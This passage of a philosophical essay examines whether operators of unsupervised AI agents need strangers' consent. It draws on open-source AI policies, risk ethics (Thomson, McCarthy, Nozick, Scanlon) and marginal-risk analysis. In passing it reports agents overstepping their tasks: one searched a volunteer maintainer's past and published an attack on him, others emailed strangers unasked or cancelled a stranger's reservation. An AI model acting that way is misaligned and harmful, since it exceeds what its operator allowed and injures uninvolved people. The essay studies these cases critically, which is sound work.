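OpenAI's argument has some merit, since an ordinary browser also fetches pages because a person asked, and nobody expects it to consult robots.txt first. An agent that opens one article for its operator is much like a browser, but the comparison fails for an agent that works through the sign-up forms of 497 forums. In either case, the operator's request shows only what the operator wants, not whether the site consents. Robots.txt also covers only the fetching of pages, and there is no equivalent for telling agents to keep out of an inbox.

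Acceptance of platform terms is even weaker evidence of consent. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms but not that they understood them. A person who accepts an email service's terms is also making an agreement with that service, and it is a stretch to extend that agreement to every operator whose agent may write to the account.

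Kadaboina proposes that services publish their terms clause by clause in machine-readable form. Before acting, an agent would have to record how it interpreted each clause, and for every action it would log which clause it had checked and why it went ahead. This would make agents easier to audit, although the agent would write the log itself. The proposal would help a third party only if that person, or a platform on their behalf, had published a policy for the agent to read.

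### Projects that refuse in advance

Open-source projects have started to publish such policies. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, 2026) examined the 2,000 active GitHub projects with the most stars. They searched dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines and the instruction files that coding agents read for AI rules, then removed false matches by hand. They found 245 projects with a policy and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. They divided the 281 policies among themselves and classified each on six points, including whether it allows AI-written code and how much human involvement it demands. Two of them independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the labels.

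Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Most (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as a contributor who has reviewed the code and can explain it, and 48.8% require people to disclose that they used AI. Projects are stricter about discussion than about code. More than a quarter forbid AI-written comments and discussion, twice as many as explicitly allow them.

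Few policies explicitly ban autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions, and 26 of these were bans on autonomous agents, so at most 26 of the 281 policies, or about 9%, contain one. The researchers still conclude that such agents "remain largely forbidden". The human-involvement requirements support that conclusion, since an unsupervised agent can't meet them, but the count of bans alone doesn't. The researchers recorded a low level of human involvement, the category for full automation, for only three policies.

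Some of the bans name OpenClaw. The policy of Starship, a tool for customising the command line, prohibits contributions made through OpenClaw or any other unsupervised agent running in a loop. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models at home, instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to edit its memory so that llama.cpp is no longer on its list of targets. Under DSPy's policy, an agent should have its user submit the contribution instead. OpenClaw's own project, by contrast, calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens", provided contributors are open about them.

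A published refusal is better evidence than anything else in this group, because the people whose time is at stake wrote it about this situation. It works only if the agent reads the file and follows it, so llama.cpp's maintainers depend on the agent's compliance just as an operator who writes "ask first" in a prompt does. The absence of a refusal is much weaker evidence, because maintainers may have no objection or may not have got round to writing a policy. Slightly more than seven in eight of the 2,000 projects had no policy that the search could find. The practice is also very new. Of 92 dedicated policy files that the researchers tracked in a larger set of projects, 84 dated from 2026.

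### One person's permission, everyone's messages

A project can at least post a notice where agents will find it, but people in a shared inbox or channel often don't know that there is an agent to refuse. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetric consent, in which one person enables the agent and many others bear the effects. The paper's example is an employee who connects OpenClaw to a team's workspace and has it summarise discussions and draft follow-up messages. The employee is entitled to read the channel, but the colleagues wrote for one another and may not know that a program is building a record of their remarks and working habits.

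Jin and colleagues distinguish the limits set by configuration from those set by consent. The account holder's settings determine what the agent can reach, but they don't show what the other people agreed to. This gap widens over time as the agent remembers more. In another of their examples, a student tells a laboratory's shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. The detail later affects the agent's answer when someone else asks who is free that day, even though nobody attacked the system or broke a rule.

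The same thing happens in private life. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics objected mainly on behalf of the people the user exchanges messages with, who get no notice and cannot opt out. The researchers had faced the same problem when they built a program to imitate one of them in conversation. They used ten years of his messages, which contained the words of 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. A university ethics board had reviewed the study, and the team removed names and planned to destroy the data afterwards.

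Wellyanto and colleagues would put the controls in the messaging service, which could notify the other person, honour a refusal for a single conversation and cut off access later. The service couldn't enforce these controls on the Apple plugin, which reads a copy of the archive on the user's own computer. No one can collect fresh consent from every correspondent in a ten-year-old archive either, since some have died or lost touch. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that draw in other people, lists further proposals, such as a visible sign that an agent is active, an opt-out for bystanders and a statement of how long the agent keeps their data. The controls that developers have built mostly limit what a device captures or shares.

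The contact rule and the experiment rule give different results when consent is asymmetric. An agent that reads a channel and reports only to its operator complies with the contact rule, however many colleagues it profiles. It breaks the experiment rule, because the operator can easily foresee that the channel will contain other people's messages. To comply, the operator would need everyone's agreement, so a single colleague could keep the agent out for the whole team. That seems fair in a chat among six friends, but in a company channel with four hundred members it gives one person a great deal of power over the rest.

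### Approval by a legitimate body

Philosophers of technology encountered this problem of the single veto long before there were agents. Engineers learn some effects of a new technology, such as a power station or a sunscreen with nanoparticles, only after people are living with it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, therefore treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and asks when such an experiment is acceptable.

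In an earlier textbook, Martin and Schinzinger had proposed requiring informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this fails for three reasons. Nobody can identify everyone whom a new technology will affect. If somebody could, each of those people would have a veto, however large the benefit to the others. And the information a rational person would want may not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger had allowed a representative group to consent on everyone's behalf, but did not say clearly whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member would have a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent.

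Van de Poel puts sixteen conditions in its place, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics:

- To avoid harm, the experimenters first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They then monitor the effects while protecting privacy, stay able and willing to change or stop the experiment, contain the risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology and avoid weakening its capacity to recover from surprises.
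- To do good, they must have reason to expect some social benefit, and it must be clear who is responsible for what.
- To respect autonomy, they inform the people affected, get the approval of democratically legitimate bodies, let those people influence the experiment and let them withdraw from it.
- To be just, they exclude vulnerable people, protect them specially or make sure that they particularly benefit. They also distribute hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

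The autonomy conditions serve the same purpose as informed consent in medicine. Individuals keep the right to know, to be heard and to withdraw, but a body that can represent them collectively decides whether to begin. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could sacrifice a few people for its own advantage, and relies on the rights to influence and withdraw, together with the conditions of justice, to prevent this.

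AI Village does better by this standard than under the experiment rule. Sage watched its agents, published what they did and changed the instructions within a day of the complaints about the Christmas emails. But it informed nobody beforehand and had no approval from an outside body. It would be hard to show even an expected social benefit from the agent that contacted Schneier, which had a day to turn $4.75 into $10.

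The main difficulty is finding a body that can consent on behalf of everyone affected. Biologists who want to release modified mosquitoes can at least ask the town where the insects will fly, but no parliament or council represents everyone to whom Autark's agents might write. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because opting out with one operator doesn't notify the others. Van de Poel regards each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to argue about the balance. The conditions can therefore help people judge a particular experiment, but they don't provide a sharp line for deciding on a release.

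### An agent that fixes strangers' bugs

In one hypothetical case, an operator sets up an agent to search GitHub for bug reports in small software libraries, write a fix for each, test it and submit it as a pull request. The account's profile says that a program runs it. The fixes are usually good.

Under the contact rule, the agent may read public code and test its fix on the operator's machine, because neither act contacts or affects anybody. Submitting the fix gives the maintainers work to do, so they have to agree first. The agent can't open a discussion to ask them unless the rule exempts first requests, but the operator can write to them personally. The agent could also comply with the rule by leaving the fix in its own public copy of the project, though this would probably help nobody.

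The operator breaks the experiment rule as soon as they start the agent, because its sole purpose is to send work to strangers. Limiting the agent to projects that have already agreed would solve this. If the operator also plans to record how maintainers respond and write about it, the maintainers have to agree to the study as well as to receiving code.

The release rule applies to whoever published the software. A framework built only to send fixes to strangers' projects fails it. If the developer made the framework check each project for a file inviting agents, and submit nothing without one, its ordinary use would pass. If somebody else deleted that check and published the altered copy, that person would be at fault. OpenClaw fails even if this operator behaves considerately, because its ordinary use involves other people's mail.

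Tacit consent is about as strong here as it gets, because a public project that lists its bugs and accepts pull requests is inviting strangers to help. But that invitation developed among human contributors, and as Hora and colleagues point out, maintainers expect those contributors' effort to make up for the time spent on review. The agent's operator puts in almost no effort. Labels can also mislead, since Shambaugh's "good first issue" label invited beginners to learn something. A robots.txt file doesn't cover pull requests, and GitHub's tolerance of the account doesn't mean the maintainers have given permission.

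A written policy settles more cases. Starship's policy requires the operator to stay away. If a project wants a human who understands the code, the operator can read and test each fix and answer questions about it, but then the agent is no longer working unsupervised. A few projects would welcome an unsupervised agent. Where a project has no policy, the operator has only an old convention that may not apply, and ought to ask permission.

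These policies also come closest in the example to the legitimate approval that van de Poel has in mind. The maintainers have authority over their own review queue, contributors can argue with them about the rules, and about half of the dedicated policy files have changed since they were created. An operator who followed van de Poel's other conditions would begin with a few projects, watch the results and leave when asked. But the maintainers can approve only what is theirs to decide, such as bug fixes for the project. They can't agree on a volunteer's behalf to let an agent search that volunteer's past and publish what it finds.

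## Why might exposing people without consent be wrong even when no harm follows?

Suppose MJ Rathbun had searched Shambaugh's past and then published nothing. Shambaugh would have lost no time or reputation, and he might never have learned of the search. Someone who judges actions only by their good and bad effects would find little to object to. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians draw no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself for some gain and imposing the same risk on another person for the same gain. The consent rule depends on that distinction. Its defenders have to show that an operator can wrong a stranger without harming them, and they usually start by appealing to a right.

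### A risk that comes to nothing

A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour sleeps on. Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks* (1985) deals with acts like this one, which impose a risk but may never cause anything unwanted. Philosophers call a risk that leads to no harm a pure risk. Smith, discussing Thomson's essay in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, notes how seriously people take some pure risks. The neighbour or a bystander could have used force to stop the man, and a court could punish him afterwards. Yet he harmed nobody, so he can't have infringed a right not to be harmed.

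McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, proposes that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. The man infringed it when he pulled the trigger. The same right explains why a researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation but not someone who hasn't agreed. Thomson had considered such a right and rejected it, partly because it implies that a driver who passes a pedestrian infringes the pedestrian's rights by imposing perhaps a one-in-ten-million risk of death. That seems much too strong a description of driving past someone. McCarthy accepts that infringements can be trivial and suspects that people resist the idea only because they still half believe that rights are absolute.

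On McCarthy's account, whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences rather than its actual ones. Two operators who set up the same agent in the same way have therefore acted equally well or badly, even if one agent sends a few routine emails and the other publishes an attack on a volunteer. But McCarthy was thinking mainly of death and physical injury. In the known agent incidents, people have lost time, privacy and some reputation, and extending the right to cover those losses requires a further argument.

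Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, uses autonomy to explain why a risk should matter even to somebody who never knew about it and came to no harm. Joseph Raz had argued that people need a variety of options to direct their own lives, and Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone who hides a trap on one of several paths leaves a walker with fewer safe paths, even if the walker happens to take another. The comparison fits some of the agent cases. When O'Reilly found OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, the operators' friends presumably still believed that they could write to the operators in confidence, but they had lost that option whether or not an intruder read their messages.

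Sebok, reviewing the article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, objected that risk "limits" a person's options only metaphorically. If the walker never meets the trap, every walk goes as it would have without it. In a later book, Oberdiek defined risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* argues that a risk in this sense is not itself a harm, because evidence can mislead. A reasonable person might suspect a trap under a heap of leaves where there is none, and the walker has then lost nothing.

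These objections count against calling a pure risk a harm, but the man with the revolver suggests that imposing one can still be a wrong. Oberdiek also concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not affect the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. Likewise, an agent that has a minute chance of writing to any one of several billion people has almost no effect on the autonomy of each. The argument from autonomy applies much better to an agent that already has a person's messages or has that person on its list.

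### Being used and being put at risk

In many of the agent cases, the operator used strangers, meaning that their involvement was part of how the plan was supposed to work. This goes beyond putting them at risk, where the danger is a by-product of the plan.

McCarthy compares two cases. In the first, a man goes for a drive every Sunday for pleasure, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, whose house is by the road. In the second, he gets equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet and a million chambers. The danger to Jones and the man's enjoyment are the same in both cases, yet many people would condemn only the roulette. McCarthy thinks they are responding to the man's intentions. He would enjoy the drive just as much if Jones had moved away, but he can't play the game without endangering someone.

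Most of the incidents can be sorted by asking whether the plan would have worked without the stranger. AI Village's kindness goal needed recipients, and MJ Rathbun's operator needed maintainers to judge the agent's code. In both projects the operator used people. The friends of a careless OpenClaw operator are only at risk, because the operator gains nothing from the open control page. Shambaugh was in both positions. The operator used his labour as a reviewer and also put him at risk of whatever the agent might do if he refused. (The question doesn't catch everything. The gym customer whose reservation an agent cancelled was merely in the way, and the complaint there is simply about harm.)

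Using someone can be objectionable even when they lose nothing they would notice. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, observes that the natural-rights tradition treats the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation, so it sets no minimum loss. He also objects to any system that lets people act on others first and compensate them afterwards, partly because such a system uses persons as means. Although a volunteer's attention is not quite property in the way a pin is, the decision about how to use it still belongs to the volunteer, and an operator who uses it for an experiment without consent takes that decision away.

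Using other people isn't always wrong, since people do it all day. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions is using the stranger. Onora O'Neill, interpreting Kant's rule against treating others merely as a means, proposed that we must leave them the possibility of consenting. The stranger can decline and lose only a few seconds. Someone who gets an unwanted email from an agent can also ignore it, though only after it arrives. A forum member whom an agent studies silently never gets the chance to refuse. On O'Neill's reading, the forum member has the stronger complaint, even though the person who got the email is the one who lost time.

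### The paralysis objection

People can avoid using strangers more easily than they can avoid putting them at risk. A toaster may start a fire that spreads next door. If the neighbours had an absolute right against risk, nobody could make toast without their permission, and the same would go for driving, lighting a stove or having visitors while coming down with a cold. This is called the problem of paralysis, and many philosophers have thought it rules out any right against risk.

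A project is very unlikely to get everyone's permission once the group is large, because one refusal is enough to prevent unanimity. Suppose a project exposes 300 people, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three people refuse. The chance of unanimity is about 67% with 40 people and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. For an even chance of unanimity among 300 people, each would have to be 99.8% likely to agree. Real answers aren't independent, since people who dislike AI tend to share their reasons, so unanimity is somewhat likelier than these figures suggest.

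Requiring unanimous consent amounts to a ban when an activity can't leave out the people who refuse. An operator who wants to send 300 emails can write to the 297 people who agreed and skip the other three, so a rule requiring consent to contact still largely works. But a factory can't keep its smoke out of one objector's lungs, and an agent that summarises a team's channel can hardly skip one colleague's half of every conversation. Similarly, a developer who publishes a framework can't ensure that none of its thousands of operators will ever affect the three people who said no.

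### Rights that give way

McCarthy keeps the right against risk but denies that it is absolute. Suppose a man suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and a neighbour who is away on holiday has plenty of it. The neighbour has a right that nobody take the drug. The man may still take what he needs, but he then owes the neighbour compensation. He may not take it for a little pleasure, or if the neighbour also needs it to survive. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that a person may infringe a right when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it.

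To apply this to risk, McCarthy multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists this expected value among several technical meanings of "risk". For McCarthy, the greater the burden, the more good is needed to justify imposing it. Making toast needs very little justification, speeding needs a reason such as an injured passenger, and exposing someone to high levels of radiation normally can't be justified.

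Suppose a hobbyist gives an agent a mailbox and a browser and leaves it running for a week without reading what it sends. It writes to 300 strangers, who each spend one minute on the message and have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an ordeal like Shambaugh's, which takes twenty hours to deal with. That chance adds 1.2 minutes to each person's expected burden, for a total of 2.2 minutes each, or eleven hours for all 300. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the comparison the operator has to make under McCarthy's account. If the agent is warning each recipient about a real security flaw in their website, the benefit easily outweighs the eleven hours. If the operator wants to find out whether an agent can turn $4.75 into $10, the benefit probably doesn't.

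The sum of eleven hours relies on the assumption that small burdens on different people add up. McCarthy thinks they do, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how. In his example, a man has a noxious chemical and doesn't want to pay for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. Each person downstream faces a tenth of the neighbour's risk, but the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times greater. McCarthy's intuition is that if using the pond is wrong, so is using the river. An agent's operator who points out how little any one recipient has lost is making an argument that could also be used to defend polluting the river.

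McCarthy thinks consent matters even when the good is great enough to justify the risk. Other things being equal, the person who imposes the risk should ask first, though they don't need to get a yes. This duty lapses when asking would be too burdensome, usually because nobody can tell who will bear the risk or because there are too many people to reach. An operator whose agent holds a list of 300 names and addresses can identify those people, and 300 is not too many to ask. The operator has a much better excuse if the agent contacts someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen. On McCarthy's account, people may therefore run some unsupervised agents without consent if the agents are useful enough, but they have little justification for running one out of curiosity.

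### Prohibit the risk, or permit it and pay

Nozick thought that risk posed serious problems for his own view, on which people have strong natural rights. He could see no principled way to set a threshold of expected harm above which a risky act violates someone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no such threshold for losses that are sure to happen.

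He considers three policies for a risky act. A society can forbid the act, even if the person doing it would pay for any damage. It can allow the act if that person compensates anyone who is injured. Or it can allow the act if that person compensates everyone who bore the risk, injured or not. The consent rule is the first policy, since it applies whether or not the operator would pay.

Nozick mentions several reasons to prohibit acts done without prior consent: people may fear an act even if they know they will be compensated, no payment makes up for some injuries, and the person responsible may be unable to pay. He also points out that consent is sometimes impossible or very hard to get, and a ban then sacrifices whatever good the act would have done. He thinks the benefit must be great to justify acting first and paying later, and that a small saving in convenience isn't enough. Someone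 therefore has to decide how large the benefit must be.

If compensation is the answer, there are practical reasons to pay only the injured. McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full compensation leaves a person no worse off for bearing a risk, just as an advance payment would. For a one-in-10,000 risk, paying only the injured also requires one ten-thousandth as many payments in the long run. Whoever pays needs to know only whether harm occurred, not how probable it was. That would be a considerable advantage with agents, since nobody seems to know how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

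But the guarantee helps only if the operator can be found and can pay. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Small losses are also hard to recover, as Nozick illustrates with pollution. If a polluter costs every person in the United States twenty cents, the total runs to tens of millions of dollars, yet no one person loses enough to justify suing. Nozick suggested group lawsuits as a remedy. A recipient who loses a minute to an agent's email also loses too little to sue over, and no lawyer is bringing group lawsuits for those minutes. When the loss is larger, such as a damaged reputation, money may not repair it. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair.

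Nozick also asks whether people may take risks at all if they could not pay for the harm they might cause. A person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and a driving ban would seriously disadvantage them in a society built around cars. Nozick thinks that those who want the ban for their own safety must compensate the driver, but that they owe nothing to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process and has other profitable ones available. A hobbyist with an unsupervised agent looks more like the manufacturer, because hardly anyone needs such an agent to live a normal life, and the hobbyist can still run one that asks for approval before sending anything.

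So on Nozick's terms, a hobbyist might be allowed to run an unsupervised agent if they could be identified, had insurance, and exposed people only to losses that money can cover. Few hobbyists meet those conditions. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm finds serious practical problems both with counting only risks above a threshold and with permitting infringements if they are compensated. Holm concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless somebody can supply an adequate threshold.

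### A fair exchange of risks

Drivers impose risks on one another without asking, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, explained it as a trade in which each person accepts normal risks from others in exchange for the freedom to impose the same risks on them, so that everyone can pursue their own ends. Nozick saw some unfairness in this arrangement, because a child who dies in a road accident has never driven and doesn't benefit when the children who survive are later able to drive.

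Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. He proposes that a fair social practice can outweigh it, provided the practice also works to the advantage of the person exposed. Total benefits that exceed the risks aren't enough if one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, likewise wants principles that respect both the people exposed and the people who act, so neither side has an automatic veto.

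Most unsupervised outreach currently fails this test. Pike got no benefit from AI Village's emails and wasn't sending any of his own. The charities that received invented claims about a benefits tool gained nothing either. Operators get convenience or an interesting experiment. Their agents tend to write to maintainers, journalists and well-known programmers, who have to deal with the messages. The exchange is fairer among people who have all chosen to use agents. The OpenClaw project welcomes AI pull requests, and a contributor who reviews an agent's code there today may submit agent-written code tomorrow.

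Sending email through an agent seems different from ordinary email because the agent saves the sender time. A defender of the hobbyist could leave out this difference and argue that everybody sends email and gets some they don't want, so perhaps the agent is only taking part in an old and fair exchange. Nozick ran into the same difficulty, since almost any two actions count as the same or different depending on the description. Russian roulette, for example, can be described as a way of having fun. Hansson's test could still give another answer in a few years. If most people come to rely on agents that write to strangers, and also have agents to handle the replies, the practice may benefit nearly everyone it exposes. Even then, it would do little for people who want nothing to do with agents, much as a road system does less for people who can't drive.

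### What each person could reject

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person can reasonably reject a principle when their objection to it is stronger than anyone else's objection to the alternative. The theory compares objections one person at a time, so many people's small objections can't be added together to outweigh one person's large one.

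Risk makes it unclear what each person is objecting to. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes the two usual answers. An ex ante test, a version of which Johann Frick has developed, compares people's prospects before anybody knows how things will turn out. An ex post test compares the actual outcomes. In McCarthy's river example, each person downstream can object ex ante only to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that objection may be weaker than the polluter's objection to the expense of safe disposal. Ex post, there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies (if the risks are independent), and an objection to dying outweighs the polluter's objection. But the ex post test is too strict. Some people will die because others fly or build bridges, and no traveller gains anything as important as a life. The test therefore brings back the problem of paralysis, because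 it forbids much of what a modern society does.

Scanlon's theory applies to principles that everyone may act on, so an operator can't pass the ex ante test just by showing that a stranger's objection to one email is tiny. Suppose 5,000 operators each let an agent send 300 messages a week, and one message in 10,000 goes to a particular well-known maintainer. The maintainer gets 150 a week, which take two and a half hours to read at a minute each. The natural alternative is a principle that operators must read what their agents send. Reading 300 messages would take an operator five hours, which is the larger burden, but the operator can reduce it by having the agent send fewer messages, while the maintainer has no control over the 150. It therefore seems reasonable for the maintainer to reject a principle that lets operators skip this reading. The ex ante test would still permit an agent that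 works alone on public pages and contacts nobody, because no one has much of an objection to that.

The ex post test is harsher on the hobbyist, since it gives full weight to Shambaugh's complaint. Suikkanen finds both tests unsatisfactory, and one of his criticisms of ex ante views is that they give moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. Before February 2026, any given maintainer had a tiny chance of being attacked by an agent, so Shambaugh's ex ante objection counted for almost nothing. If the operator had known that the agent would choose Shambaugh, the objection would have been strong, although the article would have been the same. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view fails to secure compensation for the victims of useful but risky practices. Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harms that occur and the risks people live under.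 On that view, the maintainer with 150 messages a week and the one an agent attacks both have objections that count, and an operator who won't supervise an agent has to answer both.

None of these tests requires anyone's actual agreement. They allow an operator to act on people who would say no if asked, so long as those people have no reasonable ground for rejecting the principle. An operator's action could also be wrong under these tests even if every recipient forgave it.

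### Consent that nobody gave

Such a test can look like a kind of consent. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) considers decisions that a central authority makes for a large population, such as how safe is safe enough. He thinks that consent is the most promising way to justify these decisions, but that authorities can't get actual consent from so many people. He therefore examines weaker models of consent and the idea of what a reasonable person would agree to.

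MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, also gives the best reason for caution about relying on hypothetical consent. Consent separates employment from servitude, and life-saving surgery from an assault with a deadly weapon, even though the physical events can be much the same. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against their will can't defend the operation by showing that a reasonable person would have agreed to it. That may show the operation was sensible, but the patient still didn't authorise it.

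A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient for consent. A government can't practically ask each of the millions of people its safety standards affect, but it answers to them through elections and courts. A hobbyist whose agent has picked out particular people could ask them, and holds no office that entitles the hobbyist to decide on their behalf. Hypothetical consent could cover some incidental exposure, such as an agent reading a public web page whose author it can't contact. It might also cover an urgent warning, since a reasonable maintainer would presumably want to hear about a serious security flaw from any source. It is much less plausible that a reasonable person would agree in advance to whatever an unsupervised program might do to them.

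### The consent claim that survives

A strict right to veto every risk is untenable because it would rule out almost everything people do. Those who defend the right against this objection allow some risks without consent, provided that the benefit is large enough, compensation is guaranteed or the risk is part of a fair practice. An operator who puts people at risk without harming them needs one of these justifications, but usually doesn't need everyone's consent.

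The claim about use is easier to defend, because an operator can comply with it by leaving people out. Its most defensible form is that operators should not make identifiable people part of an agent's project, as subjects, audience or unpaid labour, unless those people have agreed or the request falls within a practice that is fair to them. When asking is feasible, the operator should ask before the agent starts. AI Village's kindness goal breaks this rule. An agent that sends an enquiry to an accordion repairer does not break it. Neither does an agent that misbehaves during a test in a way nobody had reason to expect, though its operator may still have been careless.

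A sufficient good can outweigh the presumption against exposing people without consent, as the need to save a life outweighs the neighbour's ownership of the drug. The wrong can also be very small. McCarthy holds that people may use force to stop an impermissible infringement of their rights only in proportion to its size. For an unwanted thank-you note, blocking the sender or closing the agent's account seems roughly proportionate, and much more would be hard to justify.

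Of the three versions of the consent rule, this claim is closest to the one about experiments, though it leaves out people who are only at risk. It gives little support to a ban on release, because a developer who publishes a general framework isn't using anyone and can't ask the people who will later be at risk from it. The exception is a framework whose only function is to involve strangers, such as one built to post in forums and record how the members respond. Nozick's discussion of risk suggests a different worry about release. Many acts that are each too slight to frighten anyone may be frightening together, and no single person is then responsible for the total. A developer who makes it easy for thousands of people to run unsupervised agents contributes to such a total, but the complaint is then about the amount of risk, which no individual stranger's consent could settle.

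When an agent reads other people's messages, it is harder to say whether the operator is using those people, because that depends on what the agent does with the messages. If it summarises an email sent to the operator, the sender's words serve roughly the purpose for which they were written. If it builds a record of colleagues' habits from a shared channel, the operator is using those colleagues for something they never took part in, even if the record never leaves the operator's machine.

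## Would a limit on expected harm be a better line?

A developer who publishes a framework can't ask for consent from the strangers its future operators will affect, but can try to estimate how much damage those operators will do. A harm threshold uses that estimate. One version permits a release or deployment if its expected benefit exceeds its expected damage. Another permits it if the damage it adds stays below a limit, whatever the benefit. Expected damage is harm weighted by its probability, as in McCarthy's account.

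The two versions can give different results. An agent that warns 10,000 website owners about a real security flaw probably does more good than damage, but it might break a limit on how much of strangers' time an operator may take. The agent that had a day to turn $4.75 into $10 did almost no damage, so it would pass nearly any limit, but it also produced hardly any benefit to weigh against that damage. Both versions allow the enquiry to the accordion repairer without an argument about tacit consent. They also let an operator act on people who would have refused, as long as this does them little harm.

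### From Mill to marginal risk

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this idea in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that society may use power over a competent adult, against that person's will, only to prevent harm to others. The principle covers risk, because Mill counted the probability of damage as well as damage itself. But he denied that harm always justifies interference. Someone who wins a post in a competitive examination sets back everyone else who wanted it, and society rightly allows this. When an act harms others, society still has to decide whether stopping it would do more good than allowing it.

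Consent plays a smaller part in Mill's scheme. He argued that society should not interfere with conduct that affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". That would protect an agent experiment among informed volunteers. An experiment on strangers who haven't consented loses this protection, but someone still has to show harm to condemn it.

The modern debate about open AI models adds the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk of harm that would not have happened without the release. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download and alter the model, and the company can't take it back. If a swindler uses such a model to write scam emails, some of the scams would have happened anyway, because swindlers already had other models and templates. Only the additional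 scams count toward the marginal risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
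3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition. The models themselves may help to build them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six had shown an added risk from open models, not that the six were wrong.

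They then tried the steps on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. This judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and amateurs could then run it on a laptop. The missing consent is much of what makes these images harmful, so a harm test counts it. But a harm test gives almost no weight to the missing consent for an unwanted thank-you note, even though that is nearly the whole complaint.

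Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. It supplies one of the quantities that a harm threshold needs but doesn't set the limit. It also focuses on deliberate misuse. Sage wasn't trying to hurt anyone with its AI Village emails, so an analyst who began by listing malicious actors would have overlooked it.

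The US government adopted the comparison in July 2024. An executive order had instructed the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

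NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models of the same class, from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and from weights that were already public. The last comparison matters because a government gains little by restricting a model when people can already download one that is just as dangerous. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't by itself make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive too late.

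### The test in 2025 and 2026

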